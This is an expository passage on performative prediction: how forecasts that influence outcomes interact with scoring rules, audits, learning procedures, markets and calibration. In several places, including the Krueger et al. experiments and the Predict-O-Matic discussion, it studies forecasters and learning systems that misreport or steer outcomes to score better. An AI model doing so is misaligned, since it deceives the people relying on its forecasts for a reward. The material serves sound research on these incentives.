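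In simulations of yes-or-no events with straight-line response functions, for every slope up to 0.5, some fixed point makes the error as large as the general bound allows, under both the quadratic and the logarithmic score. For example, with a slope of 0.3 and a fixed point of 78.6%, the best report under the quadratic score is 100%, and the true chance is then 85%. For steeper slopes, the largest error shrinks because *f* approaches the diagonal, where every forecast is correct, and the report can't go beyond 0% or 100%.

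Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes, using the quadratic score and 1,000 random linear response functions. They stopped 52 runs that took more than two minutes, leaving 948. Here the error is the Euclidean distance between the reported and true probabilities. Its mean was 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. The quartiles were 0.042, 0.076 and 0.138. The best report was on average 0.152 from the fixed point.

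The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities (0.41) than with the strength of the forecaster's influence (0.31), measured as the most that *f* could move per unit of change in the report. This fits the two-outcome formula, since a forecaster whose honest report is close to even odds has little stake in which outcome occurs.

The simulation shows that substantial errors can occur without specially chosen examples, but the average error isn't an estimate for real forecasts, because all the response functions were linear and the influence was strong. The published trend line implies an average strength of about 0.56, so a change in the report could move the true probabilities by more than half as much. Few economists or pollsters can shift probabilities that much with one announcement.

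### Scores that keep the error small

Since the error is proportional to G′/G″, a designer can try to make that ratio small everywhere. For yes-or-no events, Theorem 5 does this with an exponential score, where G′(*p*) = *e*^(K*p*) and the ratio is always 1/K. If the slope of *f* never exceeds 0.3, choosing K = 30 keeps the error within one percentage point. In the bank example, the forecaster would report 71.4% and the true chance would be 70.4%.

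The drawback is that this score penalizes errors far more at some probabilities than at others. The expected penalty for a given misreport is proportional to *e*^(K*q*), where *q* is the true chance. With K = 30, the expected penalty for overstating the chance by one percentage point is about 3.3 million times as large at 75% as at 25%. A newspaper could hardly pay a human expert on that scale. Oesterheld and colleagues add that an AI model trained with such a score might predict much worse in the range where penalties are small.

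Their Theorem 6 shows that any score with a strong enough guarantee must have stakes that vary in this way, even between moderate probabilities. The required variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With a maximum slope of 0.3 and a permitted error of a tenth of a point, the penalty for a small misreport must vary by a factor of at least 23,000 between 25% and 75%. But the theorem rules out little when the guarantee is modest. If the permitted error is one point instead, the required factor is below 1, which rules out nothing. So some score milder than the exponential one may still keep errors to about a point.

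For three outcomes, Theorem 7 shows that no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. The possible forecasts now fill a triangle, and G is a valley-shaped surface above it. The expected score is still the height of the tangent, now a plane, at the true probabilities. A forecaster can misreport sideways, along a contour on which G is constant. The gap between report and truth then runs almost at right angles to the slope, so it barely lowers the expected score. If the misreport also moves the true probabilities uphill, the forecaster gains. With only two outcomes, there is no sideways direction, so every misreport runs straight up or down the slope.

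The unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence, but the proof's lower bound on that error is small. When influence is weak, this bound is about 1.3% of the maximum slope, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point for a slope of 0.1. The theorem rules out perfect scores for three outcomes, but there could still be quite good ones.

### Audits and repeated outcomes

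Another approach is to penalize lying. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considered a forecaster whose client may audit her. She is more likely to fail the audit the further her report is from *p*₀, the chance of the event without her influence. In Chan's "drift" model, the true chance moves part of the way from *p*₀ towards the forecast, as in the bank example.

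No finite penalty makes honesty optimal under a strictly proper score, unless *p*₀ is 0%, 50% or 100%. The reason is the same as before. The expected audit cost is almost flat near an honest report, so the first small step away still pays. Larger penalties do shrink the lie. Chan scores the forecaster by minus her squared error and derives the best report:

*p*₀ + α(2*p*₀ − 1)/(*k* + 2 − 4α).

Here α is the slope of the response function, and the expected audit penalty is *k*/2 times the squared misreport. The formula holds if *k* exceeds 4α − 2 and the result is between 0 and 1. With *p*₀ = 0.7, α = 0.3 and no audits, it again gives 85%. Suppose the chance of failing an audit is the square of the misreport. If the penalty for failing is 1, which is the largest possible loss from the score itself, the best report is 74.3%. If the penalty is five times as large, the best report is 71.1%.

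In Chan's "reversion" model, confident forecasts push the true chance towards 50%, as when voters stay home because their candidate seems certain to win. The forecaster then tends to understate chances above 50% and overstate those below. In Chan's numerical results, the quadratic score led to more honest reports than the logarithmic score under reversion, but neither score was always better under drift. A designer who doesn't know how the public reacts therefore can't be sure which score to use.

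Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee and relying on audits alone. The forecaster then has no stake in the outcome, and her best report is exactly *p*₀. But reliably detecting small departures from *p*₀ requires much of the knowledge the client wanted from the forecaster. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true probability, and that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm for failing an audit.

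In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) proved that ordinary proper scores generally fail to elicit correct forecasts when the forecast may affect the outcome in any way. They proposed a less demanding check, which scores the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between her forecast and the probabilities it produced.

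Two outcomes are enough for such an estimate when the event is yes-or-no. Suppose the newspaper prints one forecast *p* for two similar banks, whose depositors react in the same way but independently. Write *y*₁ and *y*₂ for the outcomes, with 1 for a run and 0 for no run. The expected value of the penalty (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) is then (*p* − *f*(*p*))². In the bank example, the expected penalty is 0.011 for reporting 85% and zero for reporting 70%.

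With only one outcome, the usual squared error has the expected value (*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)). The second term is smaller when the event is more predictable, so a forecaster can gain by using its influence to make it so. Multiplying the errors on two independent outcomes removes this term. All fixed points then have the same expected score, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer a run on the bank to calm. But a second independent outcome is hard to find. There may be no other bank in a similar position, and if there is one, a run on the first may set off a run on the second.

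### Is a fixed point the right standard of honesty?

So far, we have called a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after announcing it. Oesterheld and colleagues defend this standard on the grounds that readers couldn't draw any useful conclusion from a published figure if the true chance could be far above or below it.

Chan uses a different standard. In the reversion model, an event with a 70% chance before any forecast has only a 66.8% chance after a forecast of 70%. Chan counts the 70% report as honest, although it is wrong once announced, and counts reporting the fixed point, about 67.5%, as manipulation. Which figure is useful depends on the reader's question. A historian asking how sound the bank was before the newspaper intervened needs the 70% figure, while a depositor deciding what to do today needs the fixed point.

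No forecast meets the fixed-point standard in the road-closure example. The same is true in a similar example from Boeken and colleagues, where a forecast that puts the chance of an outbreak above 50% prompts the social distancing that prevents it. It would be harsh to call the forecaster dishonest for that, since the problem may be the question. She can still correctly forecast what will happen with distancing and what will happen without it, which is the kind of forecast Boeken and colleagues recommend.

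When there are several fixed points, a forecaster could honestly report any of them, but one who maximises her expected score will prefer some to others. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a fixed point that lies between others never has the highest expected score. In their original bank-run example, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The middle one has an expected quadratic score of 0.52, and the other two have 0.82. However, the forecaster's best report is 100%, which makes the true chance of a run 94.6% and gives her an expected score of 0.892.

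Some fixed points are also harmful. In the same example, readers are better off with an honest 10% than with an honest 90%. This is a reason not to treat honesty as the only goal, although it can still be a requirement. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that a good forecaster should prefer good fixed points, or ideally not consider its influence on the world at all. They suggest using a forecaster who reports fixed points only where there is a single, desirable one. That requires some knowledge of *f*, which they otherwise assume the designer lacks. A designer could instead use procedures that treat the outcome as given while adjusting the forecast. These procedures lead to fixed points without favouring high-scoring ones.

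A deeper objection comes from epistemic decision theory, the branch of philosophy that treats believing as a choice and accuracy as its goal. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss Hilary Greaves (2013), who described cases in which adopting a belief changes what is true. In one, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − *x*/2, where *x* is her degree of belief that the first child is there. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her expected squared errors add up to 2.5. If she convinces herself that the first child isn't there, the ten are certain to come out. Her only error is then being completely wrong about the first child, which gives a total of 1.

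If accuracy is the goal, it seems Emily should disbelieve what she sees. *Accuracy and the Imps* replies that counting only the eleven propositions leaves out many other false beliefs she would then hold, such as the belief that the first child is absent and the second is outside. If we average the squared error over every proposition that can be built from the eleven, the average is 0.250 if she believes her eyes and 0.500 if she disbelieves them. Emily therefore does worse by accepting the extreme version of the bribe, but she can still do better by accepting a milder one. If she is 40% confident that the first child is there and 80% confident that each of the others will come out, her expected average is 0.2485, slightly below the 0.2498 for believing her eyes.

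Emily's case is harder than the newspaper's because she would have to believe something false. The newspaper's forecaster prints 85% but still believes 74.5%, so only the published forecast is inaccurate. Emily's case still supports the fixed-point standard, though. Her only fixed point is to be certain of the child she sees and give each of the others a 50% chance, which is also what her evidence supports. She moves away from it when she tries to improve her total score.

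In another of Greaves's cases, the standard alone does not determine how confident a man should be that his leap across a chasm will succeed. His chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so this is again a fully self-fulfilling event, and every degree of confidence is a fixed point. Certainty that he will land and certainty that he will fall are equally honest and accurate, so his reason for preferring the first is unrelated to honesty or accuracy.

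## Learning rules and markets that reach forecasts which stay true once announced

A forecaster who reports 85% when 70% is the only forecast that would stay true once announced is taking into account how her report affects the event. Several common learning methods ignore that effect. They fit the forecast to the outcomes as if the forecast did not affect their probability, let the probability respond, and then fit the forecast again. If the forecast converges, it converges to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays true once announced.

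Programmers call this a stop-gradient, after a command that makes software treat a quantity as a constant when calculating a slope. The essay *Partial Agency* lists "myopia" and "directionality" as other names for the idea, and compares it to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player picks her best strategy but ignores that the others know it.

Oesterheld and colleagues make the comparison exact with a game. One player chooses a forecast *p* to score well against a probability *q*, and the other chooses *q* to match *f*(*p*). If they move at the same time, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and knows the other player will respond, she goes back to reporting 85%.

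### Performative stability

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its standard form. The paper covers any predictive model with adjustable parameters, such as a bank's model of who will default on a loan. If the model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Using the model therefore changes the data later used to evaluate it.

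A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a smaller expected loss on the data that results from using this one. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller expected loss when each is evaluated on the data that results from its own use. For a forecast, the performatively optimal report is the one that maximises the score, 85%.

A forecast *p*\* is stable if it is the best report when announcing it makes the true chance *f*(*p*\*). Under a strictly proper score, the only best report is the true chance, so the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of *f*, where *p*\* = *f*(*p*\*).

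The 70% and 85% case is an instance of one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Let ε be the slope of the response function, and let μ be how far the true chance exceeds 50% after a forecast of 50%. The stable forecast is then 50% plus μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal forecast is 50% plus μ/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.3 and μ = 0.14, the stable forecast is 70% and the optimal forecast is 85%.

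Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when influence is weak and the loss curves strongly enough. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, their bound on the distance is 100 points times ε, which is 30 points here, twice the actual gap. They suggest shrinking the gap by adding a penalty for large parameters. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for probability forecasts, because the penalty makes the score improper even for events the forecast can't affect, such as rain.

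### Re-fitting after each announcement

The simplest way to look for a stable model is to release one, collect the data that follow, fit the best new model to those data, release that, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. A newspaper that could observe the true chance after each forecast would print *p*, then *f*(*p*), then *f*(*f*(*p*)), and so on. The sequence is the same under every strictly proper score, because they all have the same best report.

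With *f*(*p*) = 0.7 + 0.3(*p* − 0.7) and a first forecast of 50%, the newspaper prints 64%, 68.2% and 69.5% next. Each round removes 70% of the remaining distance to the fixed point.

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes that a change in the model changes the data by at most ε times as much. It also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some positive amount γ everywhere, and that the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β. If ε is less than γ/β, re-fitting converges from any starting point to a unique stable model, and each re-fit shrinks the distance to that model by at least a fixed fraction. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the slope of *f* stays below 1 in absolute value.

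Perdomo and colleagues found that re-fitting can fail if any one of these assumptions is false. The improper score that equals the probability given to the actual outcome shows why curvature matters. The newspaper maximizes this score by forecasting 100% if the true chance is above half and 0% if it is below. Suppose forecasts are slightly self-defeating, so that the event has a 45% chance after a forecast of 100% and a 55% chance after a forecast of 0%. The newspaper will then alternate between 100% and 0% forever, even though its forecasts hardly affect the event.

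According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), re-fitting has no convergence guarantee when an assumption fails. It may still converge, though. The slope of the original bank-run function,

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9),

exceeds 1 over part of its range, but re-fitting converges from almost everywhere:

| First forecast | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 30 rounds |
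|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31.7% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 59% | 57.2% | 51.9% | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| 61% | 62.7% | 67.0% | 85.8% | 89.9% |
| 70% | 80.3% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The slopes at the three fixed points explain the pattern. At 10% the slope is 0.4, so each round of re-fitting removes about 60% of a small error. At 90% the slope is 0.64, so each round removes about 36%. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so each round makes a small error about 22% larger. The 60% forecast is stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, because it is correct once announced, but a newspaper will reach it only by starting there.

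The first forecast therefore determines whether a run is unlikely or almost certain. Oesterheld and colleagues see a safety advantage in procedures like this one, because the choice between fixed points depends on accidents such as the starting value and not on a goal. That is true, but the accident can still harm depositors, since a newspaper that happens to start at 61% ends up at the fixed point where a run is almost certain.

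In practice, the newspaper can observe only whether runs happen, not how likely they were. If it prints 61% for 100 similar banks and then prints the observed frequency of runs, that frequency will be below 60% more than a third of the time, and the forecasts will probably then drift towards 10%. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under somewhat stronger conditions, re-fitting on large enough samples gets close to the stable point with high probability. The bank-run function doesn't meet those conditions, and sampling noise can determine which fixed point the newspaper's forecasts approach.

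Re-fitting can also overshoot. When *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, a newspaper that starts at 80% keeps alternating between 80% and 20%. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, fit each new model to data from several earlier rounds. They proved that this method converges for a broader class of problems than ordinary re-fitting, and that it can converge faster than ordinary re-fitting ever could. If the newspaper averages the results of its last two forecasts, it prints 80%, 20%, 50%, 65%, 42.5% and 46.3%, and eventually settles at 50%.

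Averaging cannot find a fixed point when none exists. In the road-closure example, re-fitting alternates between 80% and 0%. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), jumps like this commonly arise when decision-makers act on a threshold, yet most earlier convergence proofs assumed a response without jumps.

### Adjusting the forecast in small steps

Gradient updates move the forecast a little in the direction that would have improved its score, and then wait for new outcomes. Under the quadratic score, the newspaper moves a fraction κ of the way from its forecast to the true chance:

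next forecast = *p* + κ(*f*(*p*) − *p*).

This prevents the overshooting. With *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p* and κ = 0.1, each step moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining way to 50%. A yes-or-no forecast that starts near a fixed point will converge to it if the slope of *f* there is below 1 and the steps are small enough, however steeply *f* falls. Forecasts near the 60% forecast of a bank run still move away from it, because the slope there is above 1.

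Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar local result for any number of outcomes, provided the forecaster's influence is not too strong in either direction. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee holds from every starting point but requires a stricter condition. For squared error, it requires a slope below one half, even when the steps are tiny.

A newspaper that prints the frequency of past runs is already using gradient updates. The *n*th outcome moves the frequency 1/*n* of the way towards 100% if there is a run and towards 0% if there isn't. Each step depends on a single outcome, so it is noisy, but the steps shrink over time and the noise averages out.

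The same scores can lead the newspaper to a different forecast if it learns from them differently. Suppose it tries every forecast from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, records the average score of each, and keeps the best. In the example with a slope of 0.3, it keeps 85%, which earns 0.598, compared with 0.580 for 70%. These averages include the effect of each forecast on the event, which gradient updates leave out. Oesterheld and colleagues note that two standard reinforcement learning methods also include this effect: policy gradients, which estimate how the expected score itself changes, and Q-learning, which estimates the score of each possible action.

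### When low regret means accurate forecasts

A pool can have almost no regret against its own models and still print forecasts that are badly wrong once announced. Oesterheld and colleagues use a more demanding comparison. Their comparison expert sees each forecast *p* before the outcome and knows the response function, so she knows the true chance *f*(*p*) but not the outcome itself. Under a proper score she can do no better than to forecast *f*(*p*). Regret is then

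total score of the forecasts *f*(*p*) − total score of the announced forecasts *p*,

with both scored on the outcomes that followed the announcement.

Average regret goes to zero if and only if the average distance between *p* and *f*(*p*) does (Theorem 10). The theorem assumes a strictly proper score whose variance stays bounded, and forecasts that stay within a region where *f* and the expected scores are continuous. For the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, the expert's expected advantage in a round is 2(*f*(*p*) − *p*)². Chance variation in the scores averages out by the law of large numbers, so average regret approaches the average of these advantages.

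For the self-defeating event with *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, regret depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The pool of models at 90% and 10% has a total regret of at most 0.69 against the better model, but it falls behind the expert by an average of 0.66 per round, or about 660 over a thousand rounds.

So Theorem 10 does not restore the ordinary regret bound. It shows what low regret against this expert would imply, but not how to achieve it. Gradient updates achieve low regret whenever they converge to a fixed point. The theorem doesn't require the forecasts to converge, though. The newspaper could print 10% for a year and 90% for the next, and its regret would stay low because both forecasts are correct once announced.

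Comparing the newspaper with someone who also knew the outcomes would bring back the incentive to print 85%, because minimising regret would then mean maximising the newspaper's own score. Such a person would always forecast the actual outcome with certainty, for a quadratic score of 1 each round, and nothing the newspaper printed could change that total.

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) compares the learner with the best model scored on the outcomes that model would have caused, as policy regret does. In the example with a slope of 0.3, this measure gives a different result from regret against Oesterheld and colleagues' expert. A newspaper that prints 70% every time has no regret against the expert, but loses 0.018 a round by Jagadeesan and colleagues' measure. One that prints 85% every time has no regret by their measure, but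 loses 0.022 a round to the expert.

Their algorithm keeps regret low without deploying every model, because the learner sees the data that follow each deployment and not just a score. Suppose the newspaper has printed 70% often enough to know that the chance is then 70%, and knows that the slope of *f* never exceeds 0.3. A forecast of 40% would leave the chance between 61% and 79%, so it could earn at most 0.436, and the newspaper can rule it out without ever printing it. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume only this kind of limit on how fast the data shift, and they prove that the last model their algorithm deploys is close to optimal. That result is useful to a bank that wants fewer bad loans, but it doesn't assure a reader that the forecast is honest.

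### Selecting whole learning procedures by their scores

Suppose a publisher owns newspapers in many cities, each with its own bank and its own forecasting procedure. Most procedures use gradient updates and settle at 70%. One has a programming error that adds 15 percentage points, so it prints 85%. If the publisher keeps the procedures with the highest total scores, the faulty one has the advantage. The publisher's selection therefore rewards influence, even though none of the procedures has calculated its own influence.

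This would not happen in a pool whose models are all scored on the same outcomes. If the newspaper prints 70%, a model that forecasts 85% has a lower expected score than one that forecasts 70%, so it loses weight. Selection favours steering only when each candidate is scored on outcomes it helped to cause.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates the effect in a small experiment. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers with mean zero, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. If it ignores its influence on later rounds, its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. This adds more than 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round and removes the other number's variance from the expected loss in the next.

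With ordinary gradient training, learners did not exploit this opportunity and learned to predict zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this outer loop, many learners exploited the opportunity, although the loss had not changed. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive as always present but hidden under gradient training until the outer loop revealed it.

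They found the same tendency in a simulated news recommender scored on predicting clicks. Recommenders selected by population-based training changed users' interests sooner and more, and changed the user base more for the same level of performance. This shows that selection can increase the change. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it isn't evidence of how much real recommenders change them.

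Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that a learner that has made its environment easier to predict leaves before it benefits. This worked in the small tests but not in the recommender. It also wouldn't help the newspaper, because depositors react to a forecast before the newspaper receives its score.

Selection needs many questions to favor the dishonest procedure reliably, because its advantage of 0.018 a round is small compared with the luck in individual scores. After about 6,000 bank forecasts each, the procedure that prints 85% would be ahead of an honest one roughly 98% of the time. A newspaper might never publish that many forecasts, but a machine-learning system can easily make that many in training.

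Abram Demski's story of the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine rewarded only for accurate predictions, raises the question of whether such a machine would learn to make its predictions come true. The essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes how this could happen without any selection. The machine predicts what would happen if it had crashed, then what would happen if it announced that prediction, and so on. According to the essay, each step brings it closer to a fixed point. But each step is a round of re-fitting, so this is true only where re-fitting converges. Such a machine might arrive at a 90% chance of a bank run, but because of where it started. A machine selected for its total score would also tend toward predictable outcomes.

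### Markets of small traders

The limit on a pool member's influence suggests that giving each forecaster little weight could also keep forecasts honest. Oesterheld and colleagues analysed a simplified market in which all traders know *f* and report at the same time. The published price is the weighted average of their reports, and each trader receives a proper score for her own report.

Theorem 11 covers an equilibrium, in which no trader can gain by changing only her own report. Each trader's error is at most the error bound for a single forecaster, multiplied by her weight. With the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, the exact relation for reports between 0% and 100% is

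report − true chance = weight × slope of *f* × (report − 0.5).

For *f*(*p*) = 0.7 + 0.3(*p* − 0.7), this gives:

| Equal traders | Each reports | True chance | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 74.5% | 10.5 |
| 2 | 75.5% | 71.6% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 70.9% | 70.3% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 70.1% | 70.0% | 0.06 |

If every trader is small enough, the price must also be close to a fixed point. Hardt and colleagues (2022) had proved a similar result for firms whose predictions affect the people they serve. They call a firm's ability to change outcomes through its predictions "performative power". In Oesterheld and colleagues' summary, this power limits how far a firm's equilibrium strategy can differ from the one it would choose if it took outcomes as given.

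One large trader can make the market price less accurate. If one trader has 60% of the weight and four others have 10% each, the large trader reports 76.0% and the small ones report 72.0%. The price is then 74.4%, while the true chance is 71.3%. Readers would do better to use the small traders' reports instead of the price. But as Oesterheld and colleagues observe, if everyone did this, the price would no longer be what influences the event.

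In a betting market, wealth tends to concentrate on the best forecaster, so success could destroy the small weights that keep traders honest. Misreporting partly counteracts this. If weights in the last example also shifted by the basic weighting rule, the large trader would lose weight, since her report is further from the true chance than the price is. Her log wealth would fall by an average of 0.0033 a round, and the small traders would gain. This protection depends on the small traders being well informed. If they all believed 50%, she could exaggerate and still take their money. Theorem 11 applies only to weights at one moment, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave repeated trading as an open question.

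### Paying traders for beating a rival

Most market designs pay traders by relative score, which is a trader's own score minus another trader's. Subtracting the other score can change a trader's incentives in the game Oesterheld and colleagues study, although they remark in passing that it makes no difference. The outcome in their game depends on her report and also determines her rival's score. The subtraction would make no difference if she couldn't affect her rival's expected score, as when traders forecast rain.

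Take two traders with equal weight, and pay each the quadratic score minus the other's. The expected payment is then twice the difference between the rival's squared error and her own, where the errors are distances from the true chance. Suppose the rival reports 70% and she reports *x*. The price moves half as far from 70% as her report does, so the true chance becomes 0.7 + 0.15(*x* − 0.7). The rival's error is 0.15(*x* − 0.7) and her own is 0.85(*x* − 0.7), which gives an expected payment of

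2 × (0.0225 − 0.7225)(*x* − 0.7)² = −1.4(*x* − 0.7)².

Her best report is 70%. With ordinary scores, the same two traders would each have reported 75.5%, so the subtraction does matter.

The rival doesn't even need to be honest. If he reports *y*, her expected payment is

1.4 × [(*y* − 0.7)² − (*x* − 0.7)²],

and 70% is still her best report. In effect, the traders are competing to get closest to the fixed point. Making the event more predictable no longer helps either of them, because it helps the rival too. The payments also add up to zero, so the two can't profit by agreeing to exaggerate together, as they could with ordinary scores. Rubi Hudson's joint scoring applies the same zero-sum principle to forecasts that guide decisions.

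The calculation assumes risk-neutral traders who know *f*, have no other stake in the event, and have equal weight. In Hanson's market, however, the last trader alone sets the published forecast. If her predecessor left the price at 60%, her best report is 77.5%. If the price was left at 50%, her best report is 85%, the same as for a single forecaster, because the quadratic score of a 50% forecast doesn't depend on the outcome. She reports 70% only if the price is already 70%. If a series of traders each expected to be the last, the price would move from 60% to 77.5%, then 64.4%, then 74.2%, gradually approaching 70%.

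Whether traders stay at an agreed fixed point also depends on the shape of the response function. A trader who leaves it gains only if she moves the true chance more than halfway from her rival's report to her own. With equal weights, the halfway point is the market price. She can't do this if the response function's slope stays below 1, but in the original bank-run example she sometimes can. If both traders report 90% and one switches to 10%, the price falls to 50% and the true chance to 47.6%. That is 37.6 points from her report and 42.4 from her rival's, so her expected payment is 0.077 and agreement on 90% breaks down. Agreement on 60% is even more fragile, because a small move in either direction is profitable. Agreement on 10% holds, because a trader with half the weight can't raise the price above 55%, and the true chance stays closer to her rival's report than to hers.

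## Calibration when outcomes react to the forecast

Re-fitting and gradient updates find a fixed point only if the response function *f* has a suitable shape, and they fail when *f* jumps over the diagonal. Calibration, the agreement between forecasts and observed frequencies, is a weaker goal that anyone can check from the published record without knowing *f*. Can a forecaster who doesn't know *f* achieve it?

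### An event that contradicts every forecast

A coherent Bayesian derives all her forecasts from one prior by Bayes' law. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that she is certain she will turn out to be calibrated. Dawid doubted that any prior could make her calibrated for every possible series of outcomes, and *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none can. In Oakes's proof, the event has a chance of *f*(*p*) after a forecast of *p*, and *f* jumps so that *f*(*p*) never equals *p*. When she forecasts *p*, the event happens with frequency *f*(*p*), so every forecast she keeps using is miscalibrated.

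Dawid's own counterexample is starker. Applied to the road-closure example, it supposes that a jam is certain unless the authority closes the road, so a jam happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The usual calibration score groups the days by forecast, takes the gap between each forecast and the frequency of jams that followed it, and averages the gaps over all days. Every gap in this example is at least 50 points. The philosopher Gordon Belot notes that no forecasting system is calibrated for every series, even if we group the days only into those with forecasts below 50% and the rest.

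### Randomised forecasts

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Any forecaster who doesn't randomise will be poorly calibrated on some series of outcomes, but one who randomises can match her forecasts to the observed frequencies as closely as she likes on any series.

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a simple rule that does this. The rule divides the probabilities into ten bins, and the forecaster uses only their midpoints (5%, 15% and so on). If there is a bin she has never used, or one where the frequency of jams after its forecast lies inside the bin, she forecasts that bin's midpoint. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring bins with too many jams in the lower one and too few in the upper one, because the frequency can't be too low in the bottom bin or too high in the top one.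 She then chooses between their midpoints at random.

Suppose the two bins are 40–50% and 50–60%. She has forecast 45% on 100 days, and jams followed on 60 of them, which is 10 more than the top of the bin allows. She has forecast 55% on another 100 days, and jams followed on 20, which is 30 fewer than the bottom of that bin requires. Under the rule, she forecasts 45% with probability 30/40 and 55% with probability 10/40.

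If there is a jam, it adds 0.5 to the excess of 10 when she has drawn 45%, and takes 0.5 off the shortfall of 30 when she has drawn 55%. The expected change in the sum of the squared errors is therefore

2 × 0.5 × (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30) = 0,

plus a constant of 0.25. If there is no jam, the signs in the bracket reverse and it is still zero. The sum of squares grows by at most 0.25 a day on average, so the errors grow only like the square root of the number of days, and as a share of all days they shrink to nothing.

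The bracket is zero only if the jam doesn't depend on which forecast she drew. The authority may know her rule, her record and the probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, but it must decide before it sees the draw. If it waits until the newspaper prints the forecast, it can leave the road open after a forecast of 45% and close it after one of 55%. Both errors then grow every day, and each forecast is always wrong by 55 points. The proof fails for depositors and drivers because they react to the published forecast.

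Randomised calibration is also slow. Under the classic guarantee, the total error over T forecasts can grow like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is an average error of 10 percentage points per forecast after a thousand forecasts and 1 point after a million. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) improves on this rate, but no method can reduce it to the square root of T.

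### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), did without the secret draw. They imagine a sceptic who bets against the forecasts. Each round has three steps:

1. The sceptic announces a stake S(*p*) for every forecast *p* that the newspaper might print. S must be continuous.
2. The newspaper prints a forecast *p*.
3. The outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and the sceptic's money changes by S(*p*)(*y* − *p*).

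A positive stake is a bet on the event at the price *p*, and a negative one is a bet against it. If the forecasts were the true chances, no bet would have an expected gain, and a sceptic who can't go into debt would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying her money by 20. Her betting strategy is therefore a statistical test of the forecasts, and she has good evidence against them if she multiplies her money by that much.

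Their Theorem 1 states that the newspaper can always choose a forecast on which the sceptic gains nothing. If S(*p*) = 0 for some *p*, the newspaper prints that *p*. If S is positive everywhere, the newspaper prints 100%, and the sceptic, who has bet on an event already priced as certain, can only lose or break even. If S is negative everywhere, the newspaper prints 0%, and the sceptic, who has now bet against the event, again cannot gain. These cases cover every possibility because S is continuous, so if it is positive at one point and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere between them by the intermediate value theorem.

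The proof doesn't depend on how the outcome arises. When S(*p*) = 0, the sceptic gains nothing whether or not there is a jam, so the result holds even if the authority reads the forecast first. Foster's rule balances the errors only on average over a random draw that the authority must not see, whereas here the errors balance at the published forecast itself.

To obtain calibration, we turn the newspaper's past errors into the sceptic's stake:

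S(*p*) = sum over past rounds of K(*p*, *p*ᵢ) × (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ).

K measures how close the past forecast *p*ᵢ was to *p*. It is 1 if they are equal and falls smoothly towards zero as they move apart. S(*p*) is therefore positive if events have happened too often after forecasts near *p*, and negative if they have happened too rarely. The newspaper looks for a *p* where these errors cancel and S(*p*) is zero.

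In the road example, let K be *e*^(−(*p* − *p*ᵢ)²/0.04), so that a forecast 20 points away counts for 37% as much. If the newspaper starts at 50%, the first seven rounds are:

| Round | Forecast | Jam? | Error (*y* − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | No | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.0% | Yes | +1.000 |
| 3 | 27.8% | Yes | +0.722 |
| 4 | 42.4% | Yes | +0.576 |
| 5 | 56.2% | No | −0.562 |
| 6 | 45.5% | Yes | +0.545 |
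| 7 | 53.3% | No | −0.533 |

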